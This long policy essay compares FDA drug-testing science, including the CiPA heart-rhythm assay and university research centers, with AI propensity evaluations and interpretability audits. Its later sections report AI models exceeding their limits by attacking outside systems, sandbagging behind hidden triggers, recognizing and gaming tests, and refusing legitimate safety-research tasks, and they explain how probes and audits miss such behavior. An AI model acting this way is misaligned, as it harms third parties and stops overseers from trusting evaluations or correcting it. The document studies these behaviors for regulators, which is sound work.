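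But the applicants took longer than the FDA did, needing a median of 32 months to write a qualification plan after the FDA accepted their letter. These medians come from different sets of projects, so adding them would give only a rough total. Still, hiring more FDA reviewers would probably solve only part of the problem.

The slowest projects were those on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. If tumor shrinkage reliably predicted longer survival, for example, a cancer trial could finish years earlier. Plans for surrogate endpoints took a median of 47 months, and the FDA had not qualified any. The agency has good reason to be strict, since a bad surrogate could lead it to approve drugs that don't help anyone.

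The questionnaires have a similar record. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) counted 86 questionnaires and similar measures in the program. The FDA had qualified seven of them by October 2024, and qualification took six years on average. The FDA had used only three of the seven to judge medicines, and never as the main measure of whether a medicine worked.

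One of the three, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily life. Researchers published it in 2000, and it was used in a drug review by 2003. The FDA qualified it only in 2020, and only for exploratory use, though the agency had already accepted it as a secondary measure for several drugs. The FDA qualified another questionnaire, EXACT, for a chronic lung disease in 2014. Five years later, it told a company that EXACT was still better suited to exploratory use than to use as a secondary measure. The label for the company's drug cited a rival questionnaire that the FDA had never qualified. So a test could be used without being qualified, and qualification did not guarantee that reviewers would rely on it.

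Both studies come from organizations with an interest in a faster process. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants new treatments to reach patients sooner, and employees of the drug company Genentech co-wrote the questionnaire study. But their counts are close to the FDA's own. It is harder to judge whether the FDA qualified too few tests, because accepting weak tests would raise its totals and leave patients worse off.

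A stronger criticism is that applicants pay for the evidence, which their competitors can then use for free. Private companies acting alone submitted only 15% of the questionnaires and similar measures in the program, while partnerships and universities submitted the rest. Collins and colleagues point out that the biomarker program has no funding mechanism, and suggest using the fees drug companies already pay to fund more of the FDA's review work. That would speed up the reviews but would not pay for the studies.

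### A test for dangerous heart rhythms

The FDA's achievements include the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a test based on research the agency helped to do itself. It estimates whether a drug could cause torsades de pointes, a rare heart rhythm that can be fatal.

A heartbeat depends on electrically charged atoms moving in and out of heart cells through channels. Sodium and calcium flow in and keep the cell active, and potassium flows out and resets it for the next beat. When a drug blocks hERG, one of the potassium channels, the cell takes longer to reset. This lengthens the QT interval, the gap between two points in the beat on a heart trace. Sometimes the delay sets off torsades.

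Companies had to withdraw several drugs in the 1990s and 2000s because they disturbed the heart's rhythm. In 2005, drug regulators and industry from several countries adopted two guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under these guidelines, companies had to test whether a new drug blocked hERG in the laboratory and whether it lengthened the QT interval in animals. For most new drugs, they also had to run a "thorough QT" study on healthy volunteers. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes how these studies work. Some volunteers take the new drug, some take a placebo, and others take moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, to show that the study can detect a small effect. The drug passes if the study rules out an average increase in the QT interval of 10 milliseconds or more.

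These tests measure surrogates for torsades because the rhythm itself is too rare to show up in a study of this size. They seem to have protected patients well. Ji and colleagues at the FDA write that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the agency adopted the guidelines.

But they also raised false alarms. Some drugs that block hERG also block the sodium or calcium flowing in, and the effects can cancel out. Such a drug may look dangerous in the hERG test but be safe in patients. According to *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, an account of the work of the FDA's applied research division, companies dropped some drugs unnecessarily. The useful medicines lost this way are hard to count because companies never finished testing them.

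The laboratory and animal tests could also miss a drug's effect on the heart. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* describes a database of 150 drugs, 43 of which lengthened the QT interval in human studies. The tests had missed 28 of those 43. This probably makes them look worse than they were, because companies tend to drop the strongest hERG blockers before human trials, leaving the cases that are harder to detect. Even so, patients' safety depended a good deal on the expensive human study.

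In July 2013, the FDA and two research consortia proposed a test based on how torsades starts. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Researchers apply a drug to cells in the laboratory and measure how strongly it blocks four currents: the hERG potassium current, the calcium current, the main sodium current at the start of a beat, and the small sodium current that continues after it. They then enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell.

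The model simulates a heartbeat and calculates the net electric charge that crosses the cell's membrane through the main channels. The researchers average this charge over drug concentrations from one to four times the highest level normally reached in a patient's blood, counting only the drug that is free to act. This average is the drug's score, and a low score means that the cell has trouble resetting. A score below 0.0579 microcoulombs per microfarad puts the drug in the high-risk group, a score above 0.0689 puts it in the low-risk group, and a score in between puts it in the intermediate group. CiPA also includes experiments on heart cells grown from stem cells and a check of patients' heart traces.

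### Checking the test against known drugs

The model is plausible because it follows the biology, but the FDA and its partners also tested it. A team of heart specialists chose 28 drugs and sorted them into high, intermediate and low risk, using published data and their own judgment. Researchers used 12 of the drugs to adjust the model and set the thresholds. Before testing it on the other 16, they froze the model and thresholds and agreed how accurate it would have to be for its performance to count as good or excellent.

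The freeze matters because a complicated model has many settings. If the researchers had been able to change a threshold after seeing the final results, they could have made almost any model look accurate on 16 drugs.

Li and colleagues ran the trial once with measurements taken by hand and once with a partly automated set. The model ranked a more dangerous drug above a low-risk one 89% of the time with the manual data and 98% of the time with the partly automated data. For separating high-risk drugs from all the others, the figures were 100% and 94%, respectively. These results met or came very close to the standard for excellent performance.

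The model still made mistakes. With the manual data, it rated metoprolol, a low-risk drug, as intermediate risk. With the partly automated data, it rated metoprolol correctly but placed disopyramide, a high-risk drug, too low. Li and colleagues linked both errors to differences in how the two sets of experiments measured the late sodium current. The same model can therefore clear or flag a drug depending on which laboratory ran the experiments. Li and colleagues recommended standardizing them.

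Sixteen drugs is also a small sample, and each drug's "true" risk rested partly on expert opinion. FDA staff helped develop and evaluate the model, although the freeze limited how much they could favor it. Other researchers have questioned whether the test needs such a complex model. *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* proposes a simple linear score and tries it on the same 28 drugs. With so few drugs, it is hard to tell whether a model succeeds because it captures the biology or because several reasonable formulas would sort them correctly.

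The exercise is useful to other regulators because the researchers checked their theory against cases where the answer was known. Those answers came from years in which doctors prescribed these drugs and some patients were harmed. Researchers testing AI models don't have a comparable record, so they would have to create their own reference cases, for example by training models to have known hidden flaws.

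### A supporting role in the guidelines

The ICH began revising its advice in 2018. According to *Taking the leap toward human-specific nonanimal methodologies*, the CiPA results informed the revision. The FDA put the final version into effect in 2022, nine years after the meeting where the test was proposed.

CiPA was given a smaller role than its designers had hoped. The hERG test and the animal test are still the two core laboratory studies, as *Testing the nonclinical Comprehensive In Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) paradigm* explains. Companies can add the heart-cell model and the other new methods as follow-up. A company that wants to use laboratory evidence to support a less demanding human study normally relies on a "double negative", meaning that the drug passed both core tests. Ji and colleagues found 51 FDA reviews between 2020 and 2024 that considered this kind of evidence.

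Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT study reports that the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023. But the main cause was a statistical method that the guidelines adopted in 2015, before anyone had validated the CiPA model. Researchers using this method plot the change in the QT interval against the amount of drug in the blood, which gives them more information from each volunteer. They can often use data from early trials that the company had to run anyway. Where companies still ran thorough QT studies, the method cut the median number of volunteers by 35% to 67%, depending on the design.

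Regulators had reason to be cautious about CiPA, since a missed danger could kill people and the existing system was preventing such deaths. But keeping the old tests at the center means a company may still abandon a safe drug after a bad hERG result. The old tests also have measurement problems. *Multi-laboratory comparisons of manual patch clamp hERG data generated using standardized protocols* found systematic differences between laboratories even when all of them followed the recommended practice.

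### The university centers

In 2011 the FDA started the Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation to bring universities into this kind of research. It chose two local universities, Georgetown and the University of Maryland, and funded them for three years. Johns Hopkins and a joint center at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined in a second round. The FDA expected each center to support itself with other funding after the three years.

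In 2015 the agency asked its Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to evaluate the program. The board's subcommittee, which included academics, government scientists and executives from two drug companies, interviewed the centers' leaders and FDA staff. Its report, FDA's *Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSI)* (2016), was blunt.

The reviewers were impressed by many of the individual projects, but they could not tell whether the program as a whole was worth the time and money, because the FDA had never defined success. All the projects fell within the agency's research priorities, but these were "very broad and general". Nearly any competent study of drug safety would have matched one, so a match did not show that the work met the FDA's most pressing needs.

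The FDA's product centers, the divisions that review drugs, devices and biological products, had little enthusiasm for the program. A central office had set it up without involving them much in choosing the universities or the research. Most of the centers preferred to work with scientists they already knew. The FDA was also short-staffed, with about 1,500 vacancies, more than 600 of them in the drug center, and employees told the subcommittee that routine reviews kept them from taking part in research. Travel limits made it harder for them to work with a center in California.

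The funding plan failed as well. Both of the original centers still needed FDA money after three years, but they received much less than before. Some research programs shrank or closed. Other projects shifted from the FDA's needs towards the universities' own, partly because the researchers had to attract other funders. The original awards had restricted the centers from raising outside money until the FDA changed the terms.

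### Faults of design and faults of budget

The small awards, the cuts after the third year and the travel limits were mainly budget problems. The reviewers urged Congress to give the FDA more money for regulatory science, although the federal employees among them withheld comment on that point. The staff shortage was only partly a budget problem, because the FDA also had jobs it hadn't filled, and the reviewers criticized how slowly it hired people.

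The vague priorities were a design flaw that a larger budget could have made worse by paying for more loosely chosen projects. The NRC largely avoided this problem because its licensing and inspection staff request most of its research. At the FDA, the people who knew which questions came up when evaluating drugs had too little influence over the university research. The reviewers recommended that the agency work with its product centers to list its specific research needs, then choose projects from that list.

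The FDA also made the awards as cooperative agreements, an awkward choice because university researchers could see the confidential data that companies submit to the agency only if they worked under a contract. Scientists who were supposed to improve drug testing therefore had trouble getting some of the best evidence on how drugs fail. Expecting the centers to support themselves was another design fault, because the FDA was the main customer for the research and outside partners wanted to see a record of results before they paid for any.

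The FDA quickly corrected some of this. Its next call for proposals, *Collaborating Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (U01)* (2016), came out two months after the review. The agency offered up to five years of funding, required measurable outcomes, and asked for milestones that would show whether a project should continue. It could also add projects as new needs arose. But the call still listed nine broad strategic priorities and referred applicants to the Critical Path program for the drug center's priorities.

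The program is still running, but its announced budgets overstate what the centers receive. The 2016 call allowed up to $5 million a year for each center. UCSF described the 2023 renewal of its joint center with Stanford as worth $50 million, but that is the most the FDA could award over five years. According to HigherGov, which compiles federal award records, the government committed $30.2 million to that center between September 2016 and September 2025, or about $3.4 million a year.

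## What can propensity evaluations show today, and what research do they lack?

Evaluators of AI models have no record of known cases like the FDA's 28 heart-rhythm drugs. To estimate what a model tends to do, they stage a situation in which it could misbehave, run the model through it many times, score its behavior, and infer how it will behave when people use it. Each step can go wrong, and AISI calls measuring a model's tendencies a "significantly harder scientific problem" than testing its capabilities.

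### Staging an opportunity to misbehave

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early copy of Opus 4.5). The concern is that a model working as a research assistant could quietly do safety work badly and leave faults in later models.

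In each scenario, the assistant had to change, improve or monitor an AI model at a frontier company. For instance, it might have to write training examples to make a model less inclined to protect itself, and it could sabotage the task by writing examples that would have little effect. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the kind of task, whether the assistant was altering itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. These variations act as controls. If sabotage appeared only when the assistant was altering itself, self-protection would be a better explanation than clumsiness.

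According to its instructions, the assistant was working inside Anthropic, but the researchers had simulated its users and working environment. A second AI model, the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and made up the result of every command the assistant ran. This takes little effort, but an unconstrained evaluator may invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and limited the evaluator to them.

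The measured rate of a behavior also depends partly on how the evaluator tries to provoke it. This evaluator had instructions to find misalignment by convincing the assistant that the task was against the assistant's interests. It sometimes went too far and turned a harmless task, improving a model's mathematics, into training a model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The assistants sometimes refused to do this. When the researchers removed the pressure from the instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and the early Opus 4.5 slightly more often.

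### Counting and scoring

A model may respond differently each time to the same situation, so evaluators repeat the runs and report a rate. In July 2026 AISI published figures on how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests by taking shortcuts or breaking explicit rules. According to the news site The Decoder, the rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. With that many runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's underlying rate is about 11% to 17%. The rates for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) fall within that range, so the results give little basis for ranking the three models.

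Evaluators also have to decide which runs count as misconduct. Souly and colleagues had an AI model grade the transcripts, and it flagged a small share of them as sabotage. People read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. But without a confirmed case, they could not easily tune the grader, and reading flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed. Models trained to have a known flaw could supply such cases.

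Refusals make it harder to measure how often a model would sabotage a task. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the safety tasks, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping in certain circumstances. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the task. The evaluator could also rewind the conversation after a refusal and try another approach, so one run might contain both a refusal and a completed task. The team therefore had to report results separately for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format some of the study's text because the research involved deception.

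### When does going out of scope count as misconduct?

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra raises a harder scoring problem. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

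All these attacks would count as misconduct under a strict scoring rule. A lenient rule would exclude some because the operator had left the decision to the model, so part of the 29.2% would reflect a badly chosen automatic reply. But Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had explicitly restricted the test to a list of local systems. Those attacks are much harder to excuse, though their rarity suggests that unclear instructions explained some of the original rate.

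Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination. A less skilled model with the same inclination would complete fewer attacks and look better behaved. Skill probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the models, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of this kind more often than the earlier OpenAI models. Still, a propensity evaluation should report attempts and completions separately.

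Another AISI exercise gave agents incomplete instructions. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, with live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 actions against outside parties. AISI lists the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause. Attacking outsiders was a serious failure whatever the instructions said, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from a tendency to break limits and how much from the lack of a stated limit.

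### Evaluation awareness

Even a well-scored test may not predict how a model behaves in real use if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning stage and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it was unaware, because the researchers could not see its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

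They also showed models pairs of transcripts, one of AISI staff using Claude Code for their actual work and one from a simulation, and asked which came from an evaluation. When both involved ordinary programming, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could readily pick out the sabotage scenarios despite their realistic details, and often explained that the tasks were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

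They argue that a model's suspicion during an evaluation wouldn't matter if the same sensitive tasks came up in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there. The argument is sound for work that models already do every day. It doesn't cover high-stakes jobs that developers haven't yet given them, and a regulator may care most about those.

Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

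Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. Astra may have scored 0% on OpenAI's own scope test partly because it recognized the test and behaved well. AISI's 29.2% may be partly due to a model treating the scenario as a harmless exercise, and Help Net Security reports that AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of that result. These explanations would reconcile the conflicting rankings, but neither test can confirm them.

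A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also do real damage. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning during AISI's July exercise that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, yet apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting there were part of the test. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Misconduct in a simulation is therefore concerning even if the model recognized the simulation, because it may one day mistake real systems for simulated ones.

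### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, broadly criticises this field. It compares research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time, and many scientists believed that apes were close to mastering language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published his results.

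Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. Much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In a study of models playing against a powerful chess program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

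Their third objection concerns scenarios in which researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing its work at all costs and shutting itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the original result reflects confusion about instructions and provides little evidence of self-preservation. They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing", because a model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one.

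Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that it is impossible or unlikely in future models. Some of the researchers they criticize were also careful about their claims. One group studied a model that traded on inside information and then hid that it had done so. They called the result an existence proof, meaning that it showed the behavior could happen but did not estimate how often. This is a good defense of a contrived scenario, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know how common the behavior would be.

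AISI's later work meets some of the criticism. Souly and colleagues varied one feature of their scenarios at a time, reported rates, checked their grader by reading transcripts, and published an undramatic result. The incidents of 2026 also make the whole subject harder to dismiss, since agents attacked real organizations without anyone inventing a story to provoke them. But those agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they may have been pursuing an assigned goal too zealously rather than a goal of their own. The victims suffer the same harm in both cases, but the remedy could differ. Clearer instructions might restrain an overzealous agent but not one that was hiding its aims, so a regulator would need the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

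### How many clean runs would be enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. The equation therefore becomes −np ≈ −3, or

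p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would have at least a 95% chance of showing a failure. So 100 runs without a failure bound the rate at about 3%, and 3,000 bound it at 1 in 1,000. Bounding it at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even that bound might be too loose for a popular product. If customers gave a model 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 100 failures a day.

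OpenAI has run roughly the right kind of test, but it was too small. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior with Astra as with Sol. Even if Astra had received no flags, the upper bound on its rate of such flags would still have been about 1 in 18,000.

Scoring takes a lot of work at this scale. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 clean runs, people would have to read 3,000 false alarms. When Anthropic looked for other cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests, it first scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but a search that can spot a break-in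 may still miss subtler misconduct.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator could reach 300,000 runs by repeating 300 scenarios 1,000 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the evaluator has only 300 independent observations, which bound the rate at 1%.

Evaluation awareness does more damage than either of these problems. Suppose the model recognizes a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those, and in the rest behaves exactly as it would in real use. Only (1 − a)n of the runs are then informative, and the bound becomes

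p ≈ 3/((1 − a)n).

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, 300,000 clean runs bound the failure rate in real use at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If it recognizes all of them, there is no bound, because a perfect record is compatible with any failure rate in use. The evaluator doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, since it may recognize a test without writing that it has. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. More runs of the same scenarios would reveal this tendency only if some of those scenarios created that confidence.

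### The research that is missing

More realistic scenarios would help, and the most promising source is real work, such as the tasks OpenAI took from its own staff. But researchers also need to disguise the computer system the test runs on. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A useful research program would study which clues reveal a test and how much a model's behavior changes when evaluators remove each one.

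Research could also improve the measurement of evaluation awareness. Asking a model to sort transcripts shows whether it can tell tests from real work, but, as Summerfield and colleagues point out about an earlier study, this differs from recognizing that it is being tested itself. Researchers could instead give a model pairs of scenarios with the same task and temptation, where only one scenario in each pair contains evidence of a test. The difference in the model's behavior would measure how much that evidence affects its conduct, which is what matters to a regulator. Methods that examine the model's internals might detect recognition that never appears in its text.

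The largest gap is in research on predicting how a model will behave after release. Souly and colleagues showed that their simulations of ordinary programming resemble real use, but even a realistic test can fail to predict a model's later conduct. Before a model's release, evaluators could write down how often they expect each kind of misconduct, then compare the forecast with records of what the model did for customers. After doing this for several models, they would know how large their errors tend to be. The FDA's researchers similarly stopped changing their heart-cell model before testing it on the last 16 drugs.

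OpenAI's results suggest why this comparison matters. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate on its purpose-built scope test fell from 48% to 0%, but flags for serious misbehavior on the simulated Codex tasks only halved. Both results could be accurate, since the tests measure different things. But a regulator who saw only the purpose-built test might expect a much larger improvement than customers would get. The comparison would require access to developers' usage records and a shared definition of misconduct.

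Researchers can test for rare failures by concentrating their runs on the situations where those failures are most likely. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when a security rule blocks its work, and that a rule blocks one task in 1,000. Then 300 runs of blocked tasks with no misbehavior would bound the failure rate in those tasks at 1%, and the overall rate at 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 300,000 runs to reach the same overall bound. The overall bound depends on knowing how often tasks are blocked and on being right that the model behaves well everywhere else.

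AISI has tried another way to concentrate runs, testing whether a model continues sabotage that is already under way. In results published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Researchers would still have to estimate how often models start sabotage themselves. AISI advises caution because its tests cover few kinds of misbehavior and models increasingly recognize the tests.

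Both shortcuts also require evaluators to know what kind of failure to look for. After testing Astra, AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents was a valuable guide, but that spotting failures no earlier model had shown was still "an urgent and open technical question".

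## What would interpretability have to show before a regulator could rely on it?

A model that recognizes every test and behaves well in it can pass any propensity evaluation. A regulator would therefore want a check that works even when the model isn't honest during tests, as a blood test can reveal drinking that a patient won't admit to. Interpretability might provide one, because a model's behavior is produced by its internal computation, which anyone with access to its internals can record.

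A recording of a language model's internal computation is hard to interpret. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer (one stage in the computation) produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Nobody designed these numbers to have a meaning, so researchers have to work out which patterns go with which behavior.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has looked inside its new model and found no sign of deception. That could rest on any of four claims, which need different evidence:

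1. A certain pattern of activations is stronger when the model deceives. Examples of the model deceiving and being honest would be enough to show this.
2. The pattern helps to cause the deception. Researchers would have to alter the pattern and see the deception change.
3. Investigators using the tool can find a flaw that nobody has described to them. Showing this takes blind trials on models with known flaws.
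4. The investigators have looked everywhere that matters. The developer would need to know how often the tool misses real flaws, and why nothing dangerous could lie outside the part it reads.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. AISI used probes for deception in an experiment that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers built them as follows:

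1. They told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, and followed this with a true or false statement about the world.
2. They recorded the activations at one layer.
3. They fitted a formula that separates the honest cases from the dishonest ones.
4. They applied the formula to the model's activations during the real test, averaged the scores over all the tokens, and compared the average with the model's score in ordinary conversations.

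If h is the list of activations, the formula is

score = w·h + b,

where w assigns a weight to each activation and b is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those the model produced when it was playing a liar. The researchers had to decide in advance that they were looking for deception, and they needed examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples. It breaks each list of activations into a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

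h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed feature, and each a measures how active that feature is at this token. Training adjusts the features so that the sum reproduces h closely while nearly all the a's are zero. There may be many thousands of features, but inspecting them is feasible because only a few are active at once. People, or more often another AI model, then read the passages where a feature is most active and name it.

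Feature labels are guesses. When AISI ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted flaw, through its capability tests, the most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An investigator who trusted the label might have concluded that the model was holding back on the tests.

### Signals that track deception

AISI tested its probes in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five planted-fault models and decoys. Researchers train a planted-fault model to have a known hidden flaw so that they can measure how accurately a method detects it. Here the flaw was sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

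Two of the five models underperformed. Cedar imitated the answers of a much weaker model unless its instructions began with a password. Oak underperformed only in hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, it performed at its full ability. The red team could use these triggers to prove that both models were capable of better results.

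The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded to look bigger, and the blue team already had the unpadded version for comparison.

The probes worked well on Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tasks and fell when the researchers supplied the password, and the drop remained after they controlled for whether each answer was correct. The one puzzling exception was tic-tac-toe, where Cedar tended to score as more deceptive when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

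The probes failed on Oak, giving it no higher scores when it was sandbagging. They also raised false alarms on Baobab because they reacted to double negatives. Maple looked deceptive too, but only because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared when researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

A probe can track a behavior in one model and fail in another, even when both were built from the same original, as Cedar and Oak were. A regulator would therefore need fresh evidence for each new model. It could get some the way the blue team did, by telling the model to sandbag and checking whether the probe scores rise as performance falls. Oak's scores did not rise in this test, so the team rightly ignored them.

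### From correlation to cause

A pattern that accompanies deception might not contribute to it, as the double negatives show. Researchers usually test this by changing the pattern and observing what the model does.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a given set of activations inclines the model to produce, now or later in the text. To build it, they took a thousand passages of text and calculated how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the activations at the final layer, which determine the model's next word. Averaging over passages and positions gives a table of numbers for each layer,

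J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many passages removes the peculiarities of any one of them, so the list shows the words that the activations would tend to produce in many situations.

These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some alignment tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those patterns, the tested model showed malicious tendencies it had not otherwise displayed. This is good evidence that the patterns affected the model's behavior. It also directly addresses evaluation awareness, since it suggests what a model would do if it did not recognize the test.

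Anthropic did the work, and the main examples concern its own Claude models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, so outsiders can examine the technique but can't yet examine Anthropic's most important results.

Altering activations can also mislead investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a method called honesty steering, which shifts a model's activations by the average difference between those for honest and dishonest responses. The altered models often produced confessions to misconduct they did not tend to commit. Investigators given this tool identified the real flaw in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% without it.

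Even random changes to a model can affect its performance. After their contest, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to Cedar and Oak and recorded each model's best score across several noise levels. That score averaged 9.4% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging, but also 3.8% above normal on tasks where it was performing well. To support a claim about cause, researchers should therefore predict a particular change in behavior and show that random changes of the same size do not produce it.

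### Searching without a description of the flaw

A regulator usually won't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, so it would have to search for unknown flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already does this, having audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other tendencies before releasing it. Blind trials test how well such audits work, and the results depend heavily on how hard the flaw is to find.

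Audits do well when the model makes no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, but not to conceal it, and cleared both harmless ones.

In an earlier exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective, which is encouraging because nobody had told them what to look for. But the exercise tested only one hidden objective in one model. It also had no harmless decoys of the kind AISI later used, so it gives little idea of how often the same teams would report a problem in a sound model.

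AISI's contest tested whether a blue team would miss sandbagging models or flag harmless ones, and the team lost badly. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

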